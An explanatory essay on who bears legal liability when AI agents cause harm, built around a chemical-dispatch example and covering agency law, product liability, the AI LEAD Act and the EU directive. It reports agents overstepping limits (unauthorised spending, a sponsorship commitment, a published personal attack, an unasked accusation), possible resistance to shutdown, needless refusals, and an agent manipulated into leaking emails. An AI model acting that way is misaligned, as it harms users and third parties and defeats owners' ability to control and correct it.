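# How legal liability for AI agents' actions pushes toward requiring owner control

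## Who can be made to pay when an AI agent does harm?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, with little step-by-step direction. While a chatbot can draft a refund letter for a clerk to send, an agent can read the complaint, judge that the customer has a case and pay the refund without a clerk. The law firm Baker McKenzie, which uses a refund agent as an example in a client alert, thinks that software that only produces text mostly raises disputes about content, while software that acts also comes under the laws on conduct: contract, computer access and tort, the law of civil wrongs for which a victim can sue.

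Legal liability is the duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it. Courts can place it only on people and companies, because an AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing. Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, reportedly spent a user's money without permission. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the episode as a warning of larger losses. Anyone who may have to pay for such losses has a reason to want an agent that follows directions, stops when told to and behaves predictably.

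### Who stands around an AI agent

The usual view of liability for an AI agent's harm, which Srinivasan (2026) describes and then criticises, is a chain. A developer builds the system, a deployer puts it to work, and a user gives it tasks. When the agent does harm, a court looks among these three for someone to pay. The deployer is also the agent's owner, meaning the business or person with authority over it, regardless of who holds the copyright in the software. The owner and the user are often the same person in a household, but in a company the owner is the company and the user is an employee, whose wishes may differ from the company's. A third party is someone outside the chain whom the agent harms and who neither built it nor put it to work, such as a customer or a pedestrian.

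Srinivasan objects that the chain assumes a single agent, while deployers now combine agents from several providers, and agents hand work to other agents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give an example in *Operational Agency*. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates smaller agents to gather material, which copy large amounts of copyrighted work. Nobody can sue the agents that did the copying. The user, who only asked for a report, and the developer, who built a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses, can each reasonably argue that the copying was not their doing.

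### Why the agent itself never pays

Mukherjee and Chang write that AI is "mere property" under current law. It has no rights or duties, so it cannot be a defendant. They compare it to an animal, since the victim of a dog bite sues the dog's owner or keeper. Idaho and Utah also forbid by statute any grant of personhood to AI. Even if an agent could be sued, a judgment against it would be worthless. *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, in Solicitors Journal, points out that AI agents cannot own property, so liability has to move "upstream" to a person or a company. A fine or a prison term might deter a dishonest clerk, but it cannot deter software, which has no money or liberty to lose.

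If no person or company pays, the loss stays with the victim. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, warned in 2025 of "liability gaps" in which nobody is liable for what an AI system has done (Legal Cheek, *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, similarly warned that under American law, agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, yet there might be no one to hold liable (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). For example, the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acted on its own.

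A developer can be plainly careless and still not be liable for the harm an agent does. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a user who tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and an agent that defrauds a stranger to do it. Even if the developer took too little care before releasing the model, the stranger has no negligence claim against the developer under the orthodox American rule, because nobody owes strangers a general duty to protect them from purely financial loss. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), when it refused to make accountants pay a lender who had lost money by relying on their carelessly prepared audit report.

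Lawyers disagree about how wide the gaps in existing law are. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing law can largely deal with AI harms without a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). But its statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harms that are not deliberate, while Weil is worried about conduct that would look deliberate in a human. Both could be right, since a driver burned by a leaking drum has a much more familiar claim than a stranger swindled by an AI agent.

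### Four kinds of liability

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. For example, a shopkeeper could be liable if she mops the floor without putting out a sign and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The customer needs no contract with the shop because, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains, the duty of care extends to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. If the shopkeeper had put out a sign and closed the aisle, she would probably owe nothing, even for the same injury.

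Strict liability applies no matter how careful the defendant was. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. The same rule covers storing explosives in a town. Courts reserve this form of strict liability for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe them as quite hesitant to add to the list.

Under vicarious liability, one party pays for another's wrong. If a pizza chain's driver runs a red light during a delivery and hits a cyclist, the chain pays, even if it hired and trained him well. It does not pay if he hits the cyclist on his day off, because an employer is vicariously liable only for what employees do within the scope of their employment, which excludes what they do purely for their own purposes.

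Product liability applies to the maker of a defective product. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, its design, or the warnings that came with it. A typical case is a kettle whose handle comes off when the kettle is full. Van der Merwe and colleagues call product liability a mixture because some of its standards come close to testing whether the maker was careful, although people often describe it as strict.

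One accident can support several of these claims, and they give the owner different incentives. A business can defeat a negligence claim by proving that it took care, so it has a reason to supervise its agent and keep records of the supervision. Those records are no defence against a strict liability claim, so the business can pay less only by having fewer accidents.

### "Agent" in computing and in law

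In computing, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal. For example, a buyer who bids at an auction for a collector is his legal agent. Her bids bind him, and he can sue her if she secretly takes a commission from the seller. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the threat of such lawsuits helps keep legal agents loyal.

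An AI agent has not agreed to anything and cannot be sued. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so someone else must bear the duties that a legal agent would owe. The deployer is the obvious candidate. The same work expects courts to bind the deployer even though the formal test for agency is not met. The deployer set up the software, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting on the deployer's behalf, so a court is likely to see it as the deployer's instrument.

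American legislation adds to the confusion over the word "agent." The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, as Baker McKenzie notes, uses the term "electronic agent" for a computer program that acts without human review. Such a program has none of a legal agent's duties, but a contract made through it can be valid if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

### An order for chemicals

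For example, a distributor of industrial chemicals might use an AI agent to take and dispatch orders. The agent reads each order, confirms the stock, runs a hazard check to see whether the goods can safely travel together, books a lorry and writes to the customer. When an important customer wants a mixed load in a hurry, a manager tells the agent to skip the hazard check. The distributor is the agent's deployer and owner, the manager is its user, and another company is its developer. The customer, the lorry driver and the people who live along the route are third parties.

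The agent may obey, and on most days nothing goes wrong and everyone is pleased. But occasionally two products that should never have shared a lorry will leak and mix, and the driver or the customer's warehouse staff will breathe in the fumes.

The agent may instead openly refuse, telling the manager that it will not dispatch the load without the check and leaving the decision to people. The manager can then run the check, ask a superior or book the lorry by hand. A refusal first affects the distributor, which may lose the sale, and the customer, who has to wait. If the customer is a waterworks that is short of disinfectant, a needless refusal also puts at risk the people who rely on its water, who may have no dealings with the distributor.

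Or the agent may override the manager, acting against its instructions or beyond them. It cancels the order and, unasked, writes to the customer that the distributor tried to ship an unsafe load. The customer gets no delivery, although no person decided to cancel it. The distributor may have broken a contract and lost an account, and if the agent misread a product code, the accusation is also false. Such a letter is plausible. Stanciuc reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

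An agent that quietly runs the check after the manager has told it not to, or pretends to have dispatched the load, has overridden him rather than refused, even if it meant well and the override is small. A refusal is principled if the agent makes it because the instruction would break the law or seriously harm others. An agent can also refuse out of error or excess caution, and the manager may see exactly the same message. Both a refusal and an override keep the agent from sending the unchecked load. The override protects the driver better only if the manager would otherwise have dispatched the load himself, and it does so by taking the decision away from him.

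### From paying to controlling

The argument that liability pushes toward owner control runs in three steps:

1. The owner pays for what the agent does.
2. An owner who pays wants owner control, meaning the power to instruct, limit, monitor, correct and stop the agent.
3. Lawmakers and courts come to expect that control, and hold its absence against the owner.

Baker McKenzie reads American law to mean that courts and regulators will generally look to the people and companies behind an agent. California already bars a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But liability could also fall on the developer, not just the owner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build". A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which Stanciuc describes, targets developers who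 fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. If developers are held liable, they will want control themselves, and they may build in limits that the owner cannot switch off.

The second step is the ordinary theory of tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that the prospect of judgments and costly settlements can push companies toward safer practices. Several US senators reasoned the same way when they called for both the makers and the users of advanced models to be liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The theory predicts only that an owner will want to make fewer payouts, and controlling the agent is one way to do that.

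There are already signs of the third step. Baker McKenzie advises companies to expect that they will have to "govern, monitor, and explain" what their agents do, and cites guidance from federal cybersecurity agencies that urges human oversight, narrow access rights and logs. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard that sorts AI systems as medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is accountable for them. New York City's chatbot, which told businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, is a Pomeranian because it poses a small risk and has a clear owner. A dangerous system that no one controls is a wolf, an animal that medieval communities set out to eliminate. In this scheme, a system is more "domesticated"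 the more responsive it is to the person or company using it.

One objection is that liability may also make a company want an agent that refuses some orders. If the driver is hurt, the distributor will pay for the manager's order, so it may be glad of an agent that refuses him. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a similar proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors for "Law-Following AIs", agents for high-stakes work that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would advance their principals' goals. *AI Agents and the Law* likewise recommends training agents to be loyal to the principal except where the action would break the law. Such an agent is less obedient, but it can still be under the distributor's control, because after it refuses, the distributor can correct it, switch it off or send the load some other way. Whether the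 refusal leaves the distributor better off financially depends on the profit on the order, the odds of an accident and how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

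## Is the deployer liable as an employer would be?

If a human dispatcher at the chemical distributor carelessly skipped the hazard check and the load leaked, the distributor would have to compensate the injured lorry driver, however well it had trained the dispatcher. It is unsettled whether the distributor would have to pay on the same terms if an AI agent skipped the check. On a strict reading of American law it would not, because employer liability belongs to agency law, and only people and organisations can be legal agents. Several scholars want courts to hold the deployer liable as an employer would be anyway. But an employer's liability depends on control, so extending the rule to software could reward a business for controlling its agent less.

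The question matters most when no person was careless. If a manager orders the agent to skip the check, the distributor is liable for the manager's conduct because the manager is an ordinary employee. The case is harder when the agent skips the check on its own, perhaps because it misread a product code.

### Agency, authority and employment

The main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that summarises American case law. Its restatements are not statutes, but Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that courts and legislatures widely treat this one as authoritative.

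In an agency relationship, the legal agent must consent to act for the principal and must act under his control, though that control need not be complete. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Institute's comment that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". But the principal keeps the right to give lawful instructions, and he can withdraw the agent's authority at almost any time by telling her so, even if he had agreed not to.

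Whether a legal agent's dealings bind the principal depends on her authority. She has actual authority to do whatever she reasonably believes he wants her to do, including details he never mentioned. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, a principal wants a document to arrive by 10 a.m. the next day and allows up to $100 for delivery. His legal agent may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service, because the post has been unreliable and the price is within the limit. If she spends $150, she has exceeded her authority and may owe the extra $50 herself.

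Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe that someone may act for the principal, if that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did, such as giving that person a senior title and a business card. Suppose the distributor's AI agent answers customers from the company's address and usually quotes its prices. If courts applied the same rule to software, a customer could hold the distributor to a 15% discount the agent offered, even though the manager had privately capped discounts at 5%. Withdrawing the agent's power to give discounts would not protect the distributor until customers had reason to know about it.

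An injured stranger relies on a different rule, employer liability, which lawyers also call *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The claim has three parts:

1. The worker committed a tort, for example by failing to take reasonable care.
2. The worker was an employee. For the American Law Institute, the test is whether the principal controls the "manner and means" of the work, or would be entitled to. Unpaid work counts too.
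3. The worker was acting within the scope of employment. This covers the work that the employer assigned and any course of conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent venture that the worker did not mean to serve the employer.

An employer is liable if its driver hits someone during what lawyers call a "detour", such as stopping for a sandwich on the way to a delivery. That liability does not extend to a "frolic", such as taking the lorry to the seaside for the weekend.

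Independent contractors are not employees. If the distributor hires a haulage firm and sets only the destination and deadline, it is generally not liable when the firm's driver speeds, because it has no say in how the firm does the work. If it puts its own driver in its own lorry and sets his route, his hours and the order of his stops, he is an employee. Courts also consider who owns the equipment and how long the relationship lasts, but the central question is control over how the worker does the job.

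### The case for treating deployers as employers

Kolt calls Samir Chopra and Laurence White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) the most comprehensive treatment of software and agency law. Anat Lior later proposed employer liability as a model for harm done by AI. Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) argues that the deployer should be the one held liable.

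Huberman starts from a gap in the law of negligence. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither its designer nor its user could foresee, so a victim may be unable to trace the accident to anyone's carelessness. The law then treats the accident much as it would treat a lightning strike, and the victim bears the cost. Huberman thinks this is unfair. Deployers should pay for tortious harm that their machines cause in the course of deployment, and the law should recognise the machines as "pure legal agents", which can make a principal liable without being persons themselves. (Roman law had a rough precedent in its treatment of slaves.)

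Under this proposal, the driver would have to show that a careful dispatcher would have run the hazard check and that the agent was dispatching goods for the distributor at the time. He would not need to identify a careless programmer or manager.

Another argument, made by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin and quoted by Kolt, is that people should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. If the distributor had to pay for a human dispatcher's mistakes but not for the software's, the law would in effect subsidise the replacement, at the expense of drivers and warehouse staff. This seems to me the best reason for the employer analogy, since it holds even if AI agents are safer than people on average.

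### Supervising software

An employer who is liable for employees' mistakes has familiar ways to reduce them, which Kolt groups into incentives, monitoring and enforcement. He thinks all three work less well on AI agents.

A distributor could pay its dispatchers a bonus for every year without an accident, but a bonus would not make an AI agent more careful, because the agent pursues whatever goals its makers and users have given it. A developer could build an agent that valued having its own money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver objects that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents frequently do harm through disloyalty, as when a chief executive enriches himself at the shareholders' expense, but AI agents more often do harm because they cannot handle an unfamiliar task, which a bonus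 would not fix.

Monitoring is expensive when an agent works much faster than people can read. Some decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards. If a person has to check every step, the business loses most of the benefit of using an agent. A second AI agent can watch the first, but it may have similar faults, and someone still has to fix the problems it finds.

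As for enforcement, punishment does not deter software. Switching an agent off is the equivalent of dismissing an employee, but it can be costly once a business depends on the agent, and Kolt warns that some agents may be able to resist being switched off.

Kolt offers this as a reason to develop new methods of governing AI agents, but it also matters for owner control. A deployer can't count on an AI agent to take some care for the sake of its job and reputation, as an employer can with most employees. If the deployer has to pay for accidents, it has to prevent them directly, with narrow permissions, spending caps, approval for risky steps and a reliable way to stop the agent. Employer liability would push a deployer toward tighter control than most companies have over their staff. Some of that control is also easier to get with AI agents. Kolt points out that developers can design them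 to record their actions automatically, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people.

### Consent, split control and the limits of the job

An AI agent does not meet the formal test for agency because it cannot consent. Kolt adds that both parties to an agency relationship must be "persons", meaning individuals, organisations, governments or other entities that can legally hold rights and owe duties.

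This objection is serious for the duties that a legal agent owes to the principal, such as loyalty, because the agent took them on by agreeing to act. It is much less serious when the duty is owed to an injured stranger. It makes no difference to the lorry driver whether the dispatcher consented to her job, and a rule that exists to protect him could do without her consent, which is the idea behind Huberman's new legal category.

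A bigger difficulty is that control is split. Agency law assumes one principal directing one legal agent, but Cheong and colleagues describe how many parties direct an AI agent at once. One company trains the model, another may run it, a developer wraps it in software that gives it tools and standing instructions, other firms supply the tools, and the user types a request. The user cannot see or change most of these influences. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls the developers "shadow principals" because their influence over the agent is persistent and extensive but hidden, even while the agent supposedly acts for its user. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, similarly calls the developer "a third person in the room".

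These parties may want different things. *AI Agents and the Law* cites the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, which ranked a platform's instructions above a developer's, and a developer's above a user's. A platform could therefore instruct a shopping agent to favour certain sellers. The agent might then buy an item for $450 that was on sale elsewhere for $425, and the user might never find out. A human legal agent who did this would break her duty of loyalty. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

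Outsiders can also take control. In another study that Cheong and colleagues cite, an agent disclosed 124 emails, including Social Security numbers and medical records, after someone other than its owner presented the request as urgent.

Because control is split, an overnight update by the developer might cause the distributor's agent to skip the check. The distributor could train a human dispatcher, but it probably cannot retrain the model. Even people who favour employer liability disagree about who the employer is. Huberman chooses the deployer, while Lior, according to Cheong and colleagues, would hold the company that provides the AI liable. Cheong and colleagues think the doctrine does not fit AI agents at all, but they keep its underlying idea that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to manage the risk. Lee would also adapt agency law rather than abandon it.

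Still, split control is a better reason to add defendants than to excuse the deployer. The distributor chose the agent, connected it to the order system and decided which steps a person had to approve. It may have been the only party that could have made the lorry wait until the hazard check was complete.

An employer is liable only for an employee's wrongs, so a court would also have to decide when software has been careless. Cheong and colleagues observe that courts judge surgeons and brokers by standards built up through licensing exams, professional codes and decades of malpractice cases. No such standard exists for AI agents, and a court can't infer from a high benchmark score how a careful agent behaves. Where an agent has taken over a human job, the court could ask what a careful person would have done. This would be harder for a task that no person ever did, such as repricing thousands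 of products every minute.

The scope of employment is also hard to apply to AI agents, because courts developed its limits for human failings. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a federal appeals court held the government liable after a drunken sailor, returning to his ship at night, opened the valves of the dry dock holding it. AI agents do not drink or run private errands, so Cheong and colleagues think the usual tests do not carry over to them.

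On one view, an AI agent never leaves the scope of its job, so its deployer would be liable for everything it did. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote in 2000 that only in science fiction would a computer go on "a frolic of its own", a remark that Kolt now considers dated. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Yao argues that when an agent replaces its user's goal with one the user never saw, it is on a "computational frolic" and the user's liability ends.

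The Restatement's wording allows either result. An agent that skips the hazard check to meet a delivery deadline is still serving the distributor's purpose, if badly, while one that starts mining cryptocurrency on the distributor's servers is not. Even then, the agent has no purposes of its own in the sense that a human employee does.

### Contractor, tool or dangerous animal

Courts could also compare an AI agent with something other than an employee. The comparison they choose affects when the owner has to pay damages and whether tighter control reduces how much the owner owes.

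| If the agent is like | The owner pays when | Tighter control by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| an employee | the agent does wrong in the course of its work | prevents accidents, but is no defence after one |
| an independent contractor | the owner chose or supervised it carelessly, or could not delegate the duty | prevents accidents, but may turn the contractor into an employee |
| a tool | the owner used it carelessly | prevents accidents and helps to prove care |
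| a dangerous animal | it does the kind of harm that makes it dangerous | prevents accidents, but is no defence after one |

The tool analogy is closest to existing law. The Restatement's 2006 commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Yao would keep the analogy for software that a person controls step by step, such as a calculator or a search engine, and leave defects in such software to product liability. The analogy fits an agent less well, because a person who asks for the cheapest flight to a conference does not choose which airlines the agent searches or when it enters the card number. If courts treat the agent as a tool anyway, the victim has to prove that someone used or made it badly, which brings back the gap that Huberman wants to close.

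Under the animal analogy, the victim would not need that proof. Huberman rejects the analogy because strict liability for wild animals and explosives is based on their unusual danger, whereas an autonomous machine such as a self-driving car may be safer than the person it replaces.

This depends on the task, though. An agent that dispatches reactive chemicals without supervision is a better candidate for strict liability than one that books flights. The older common-law rule for domestic animals is perhaps a closer fit. A dog's owner is strictly liable if he knew that particular dog was dangerous. Similarly, a deployer would be strictly liable once it knew that its agent tended to skip checks. But this rule would give the deployer a reason not to read the agent's logs.

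### Paying less by controlling less

The contractor analogy is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that liability pushes toward owner control. If owners are liable for agents they control closely but not for agents they leave alone, they can save money by leaving their agents alone. Oliver, quoted by Kolt, warns that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

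Suppose that supervising the agent costs the distributor $20,000 a year and cuts the number of leaks from four a year to one, and that each leak does $50,000 of harm to other people. If the distributor is liable as an employer whether or not it supervises, it pays $200,000 a year without supervision and $70,000 with it, so it supervises. If a court instead treats an unsupervised agent as an independent contractor, the distributor pays nothing without supervision and still pays $70,000 with it, so it stops supervising. Unless someone else is liable, the victims then bear the whole $200,000 a year.

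Yao comes close to proposing such a rule, at least for users. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together, and asks where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. Yao likens the arrangement to hiring a contractor if the user set only the goal and the agent chose the means. The user is then generally not liable for harmful means he neither controlled nor knowingly approved. Liability should instead fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide powers.

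Yao's main example comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Under Yao's approach, a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment. The companies behind the agent may be liable if they let it agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

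This result is attractive for Heyneman, a private user who had little say in how the agent worked. It would not automatically help the distributor, because Yao moves liability toward deployers as well as developers, and the distributor is a deployer. But a distributor that bought a ready-made ordering agent, typed "get the orders out on time" and never looked at it again would argue that it was only a user and that the seller was the deployer. That argument would be more persuasive if the distributor had configured little of the agent itself.

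Several replies together remove most of the incentive. The simplest rests on the wording of the employer rule, in which the American Law Institute asks whether the principal controls the work *or has the right to control it*. A company does not turn its staff into contractors by failing to supervise them. Likewise, a distributor that could rewrite its agent's instructions, narrow its permissions or switch it off would keep the right to control it even if it never did so. To lose that right, it would need an agent it could not direct or stop, which few businesses would want to buy. This reply is weaker where the owner never had the missing control, for instance over how the developer trained the model.

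Yao argues that users can bear a larger share of the fault if they knowingly put an agent into an autonomous mode after a clear warning and with a real chance to review its actions. If Heyneman had given the agent blanket power to make payments, he might have had to bear part of the loss. In February 2026, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and Yao applies the same reasoning to that case. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom and had not read the post before it went out. Yao would base the operator's liability on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. Yao would also let a court draw conclusions against a company from gaps in logs it controlled, so the company could not protect itself by keeping no records.

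Under negligence law, an owner can also be liable for its own carelessness, even if it is not liable for the agent's. Kolt cites a Restatement rule that makes a principal liable for harm caused by negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" a legal agent. A distributor that lets software dispatch hazardous goods with no safeguard would be easy to sue under this rule. But the rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. The victim also has to prove what reasonable supervision would have been, which is difficult while the technology is new.

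Some duties stay with whoever owes them, no matter who does the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver paid a mechanic to overhaul her car's brakes, but they later failed and she hit another car. The California Supreme Court held her liable for the mechanic's carelessness, even though she had no reason to suspect a fault, because a car owner cannot delegate the duty to keep the brakes in working order. American courts apply a similar rule to work that is dangerous unless someone takes special precautions. Shipping reactive chemicals could well count as such work. If so, the distributor would gain nothing by calling its agent a contractor. The label would be more useful to a company whose agent only books meeting rooms, but that company would also face less liability from an accident.

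Kolt's proposed test would avoid the problem by dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to pay for it. An owner that could supervise its agent would therefore not reduce its liability by choosing not to. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy also makes it harder to escape liability this way, although it does not settle how much each party should pay.

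The incentive to give up control probably still exists only in cases where the owner is a small customer with little technical control, it can delegate the duty, and the harm was hard to foresee. No one knows how courts will treat these cases. Yao acknowledges that the framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tested against actual judgments.

Even in those cases, control would tend to move to the developer rather than disappear. Yao wants developers to build agents that regularly check their course against the user's goals, keep tamper-evident records, and ask for confirmation before any step that is irreversible, financially significant or likely to affect third parties. A developer that had to pay for its customers' accidents would have good reason to add these features and stop customers from turning them off. If an agent abandons its user's goal altogether, Yao would hold the developer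 strictly liable for a defective design, because it sold a system that could drift that far without checking with the user.

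## When is an agent's behaviour a product defect?

Yao's suggestion that a developer should pay when its agent abandons the user's goal falls under product liability. A driver hurt by a leaking load could sue the company that built the agent, without having to work out who "employed" the software, if he could show that the agent was defective. An agent might be defective because nobody could stop it, which is a reason for owner control, or because it did exactly what the manager told it to do, which is a reason for limits that the owner cannot remove.

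### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute set out the tests for manufacturing, design and warning defects in a 1998 restatement on product liability, separate from its restatement on agency.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design, such as a kettle that leaves the factory with a rivet missing. The maker is liable however careful it was. The driver's lawyer might argue that the developer meant the agent to run the hazard check every time, so an agent that skips it departs from its design. But every customer runs the same model, so a court would probably treat the fault as a design defect.

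A design defect affects every copy. Under the 1998 restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Some states also let a claimant win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Suppose the developer could have locked the lorry booking until the hazard check returned a result. The lock would cost $100,000 a year to build and maintain, and would prevent ten leaks a year across all customers, each doing $50,000 of harm. Since it would prevent $500,000 of harm a year for $100,000, the driver has a good case unless the lock makes the agent much less useful.

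A plaintiff would have trouble proposing a better model, because nobody can identify the part of a trained model that made it skip a check, and retraining that fixes one fault may introduce another. It is easier to propose a control in the ordinary software around the model, such as a lock, an approval step, a spending cap or a stop command. A jury can understand these controls, and a competitor may already sell them. The design test therefore probably pushes developers toward external controls before it pushes them toward models with better judgement.

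A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. The developer could state in the manual that the agent sometimes skips steps when a deadline is close. Such a warning would help with risks that no reasonable design removes, but it generally does not replace a safer design that was reasonably available.

### Is software a product?

These tests apply only if the agent is a product. The 1998 restatement defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, and includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Software fits this definition awkwardly, because a company that supplies it by subscription and configures it for each customer looks more like a service provider. Someone hurt by a service usually has to prove negligence.

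Courts are also reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued after her son was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial. An algorithm had estimated the risk of releasing him. Another federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under the state's product liability statute, partly because it supplied information and guidance.

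More recent rulings separate the design of software from what it expresses. In 2023, a federal judge in California assessed individual features of social media platforms, such as parental controls and age checks, instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the maker of a chatbot he had talked to for months. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in the conversations. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

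This distinction should help people injured by agents. The fumes in the lorry come from a booking the agent made, whether or not anyone believed what it wrote. The objection that the agent is a service is harder to answer, especially if the developer tailored it to the distributor's warehouse.

### The AI LEAD Act

A bill from US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would end the dispute by classing AI systems as products. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that takes actions. A developer would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could sue in federal court.

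A deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. If a manager ordered the agent to skip the hazard check, the distributor might meet the second condition. The bill also counts anyone who "owns" a covered product as a developer, so a distributor that bought the software outright, and not just a licence to use it, might be a developer from the start.

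If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can also be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been, and may then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is in court and solvent, the court must dismiss a deployer that neither modified nor misused the system. A distributor could therefore protect itself by buying from a solvent American developer, leaving the agent unmodified and using it as intended. The bill gives the distributor much less reason to supervise the agent than employer liability would.

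Developers could not use contract terms to unreasonably limit this liability, because the bill would make such terms unenforceable. States could keep stronger protections. Senators Durbin and Hawley, who introduced the bill in September 2025, stress that it prescribes no particular safety steps and relies on the threat of liability to make companies choose them. Congress has not enacted the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

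### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats a company that provides an AI system as a manufacturer. It replaces a 1985 law, and EU member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's faults, so a developer would still be liable if it based its ordering agent on a free model.

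A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in attention. A maker cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after its sale. Suppose managers praise the distributor's agent for fast dispatch, and over several months it learns to skip checks that slow it down. Huberman worried about this gap in negligence law. The directive's preamble addresses it by stating that a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm.

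One defence could reopen part of this gap. A maker escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control could not have revealed the defect. This defence looks weak for familiar behaviour, such as skipping a step to finish sooner, and stronger for behaviour that nobody has seen in an agent before. States may depart from the defence within limits. The law firm Covington (2025), which tracks the national laws, lists nine states that have kept it or plan to, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

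#### Control after the sale

Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. The ability to supply updates is enough to count as control. If an update makes the distributor's agent start skipping checks, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the agent was not defective when sold.

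The directive does not require updates, and a maker is not at fault if the owner fails to install one. But a developer that remains liable for an agent has a strong reason to keep the power to watch, correct and disable it. In theory, the developer could instead try to reduce its liability by handing over a finished copy that it cannot update, much as an owner might try to pay less by controlling less. This would be impractical for an agent that runs on the developer's own servers.

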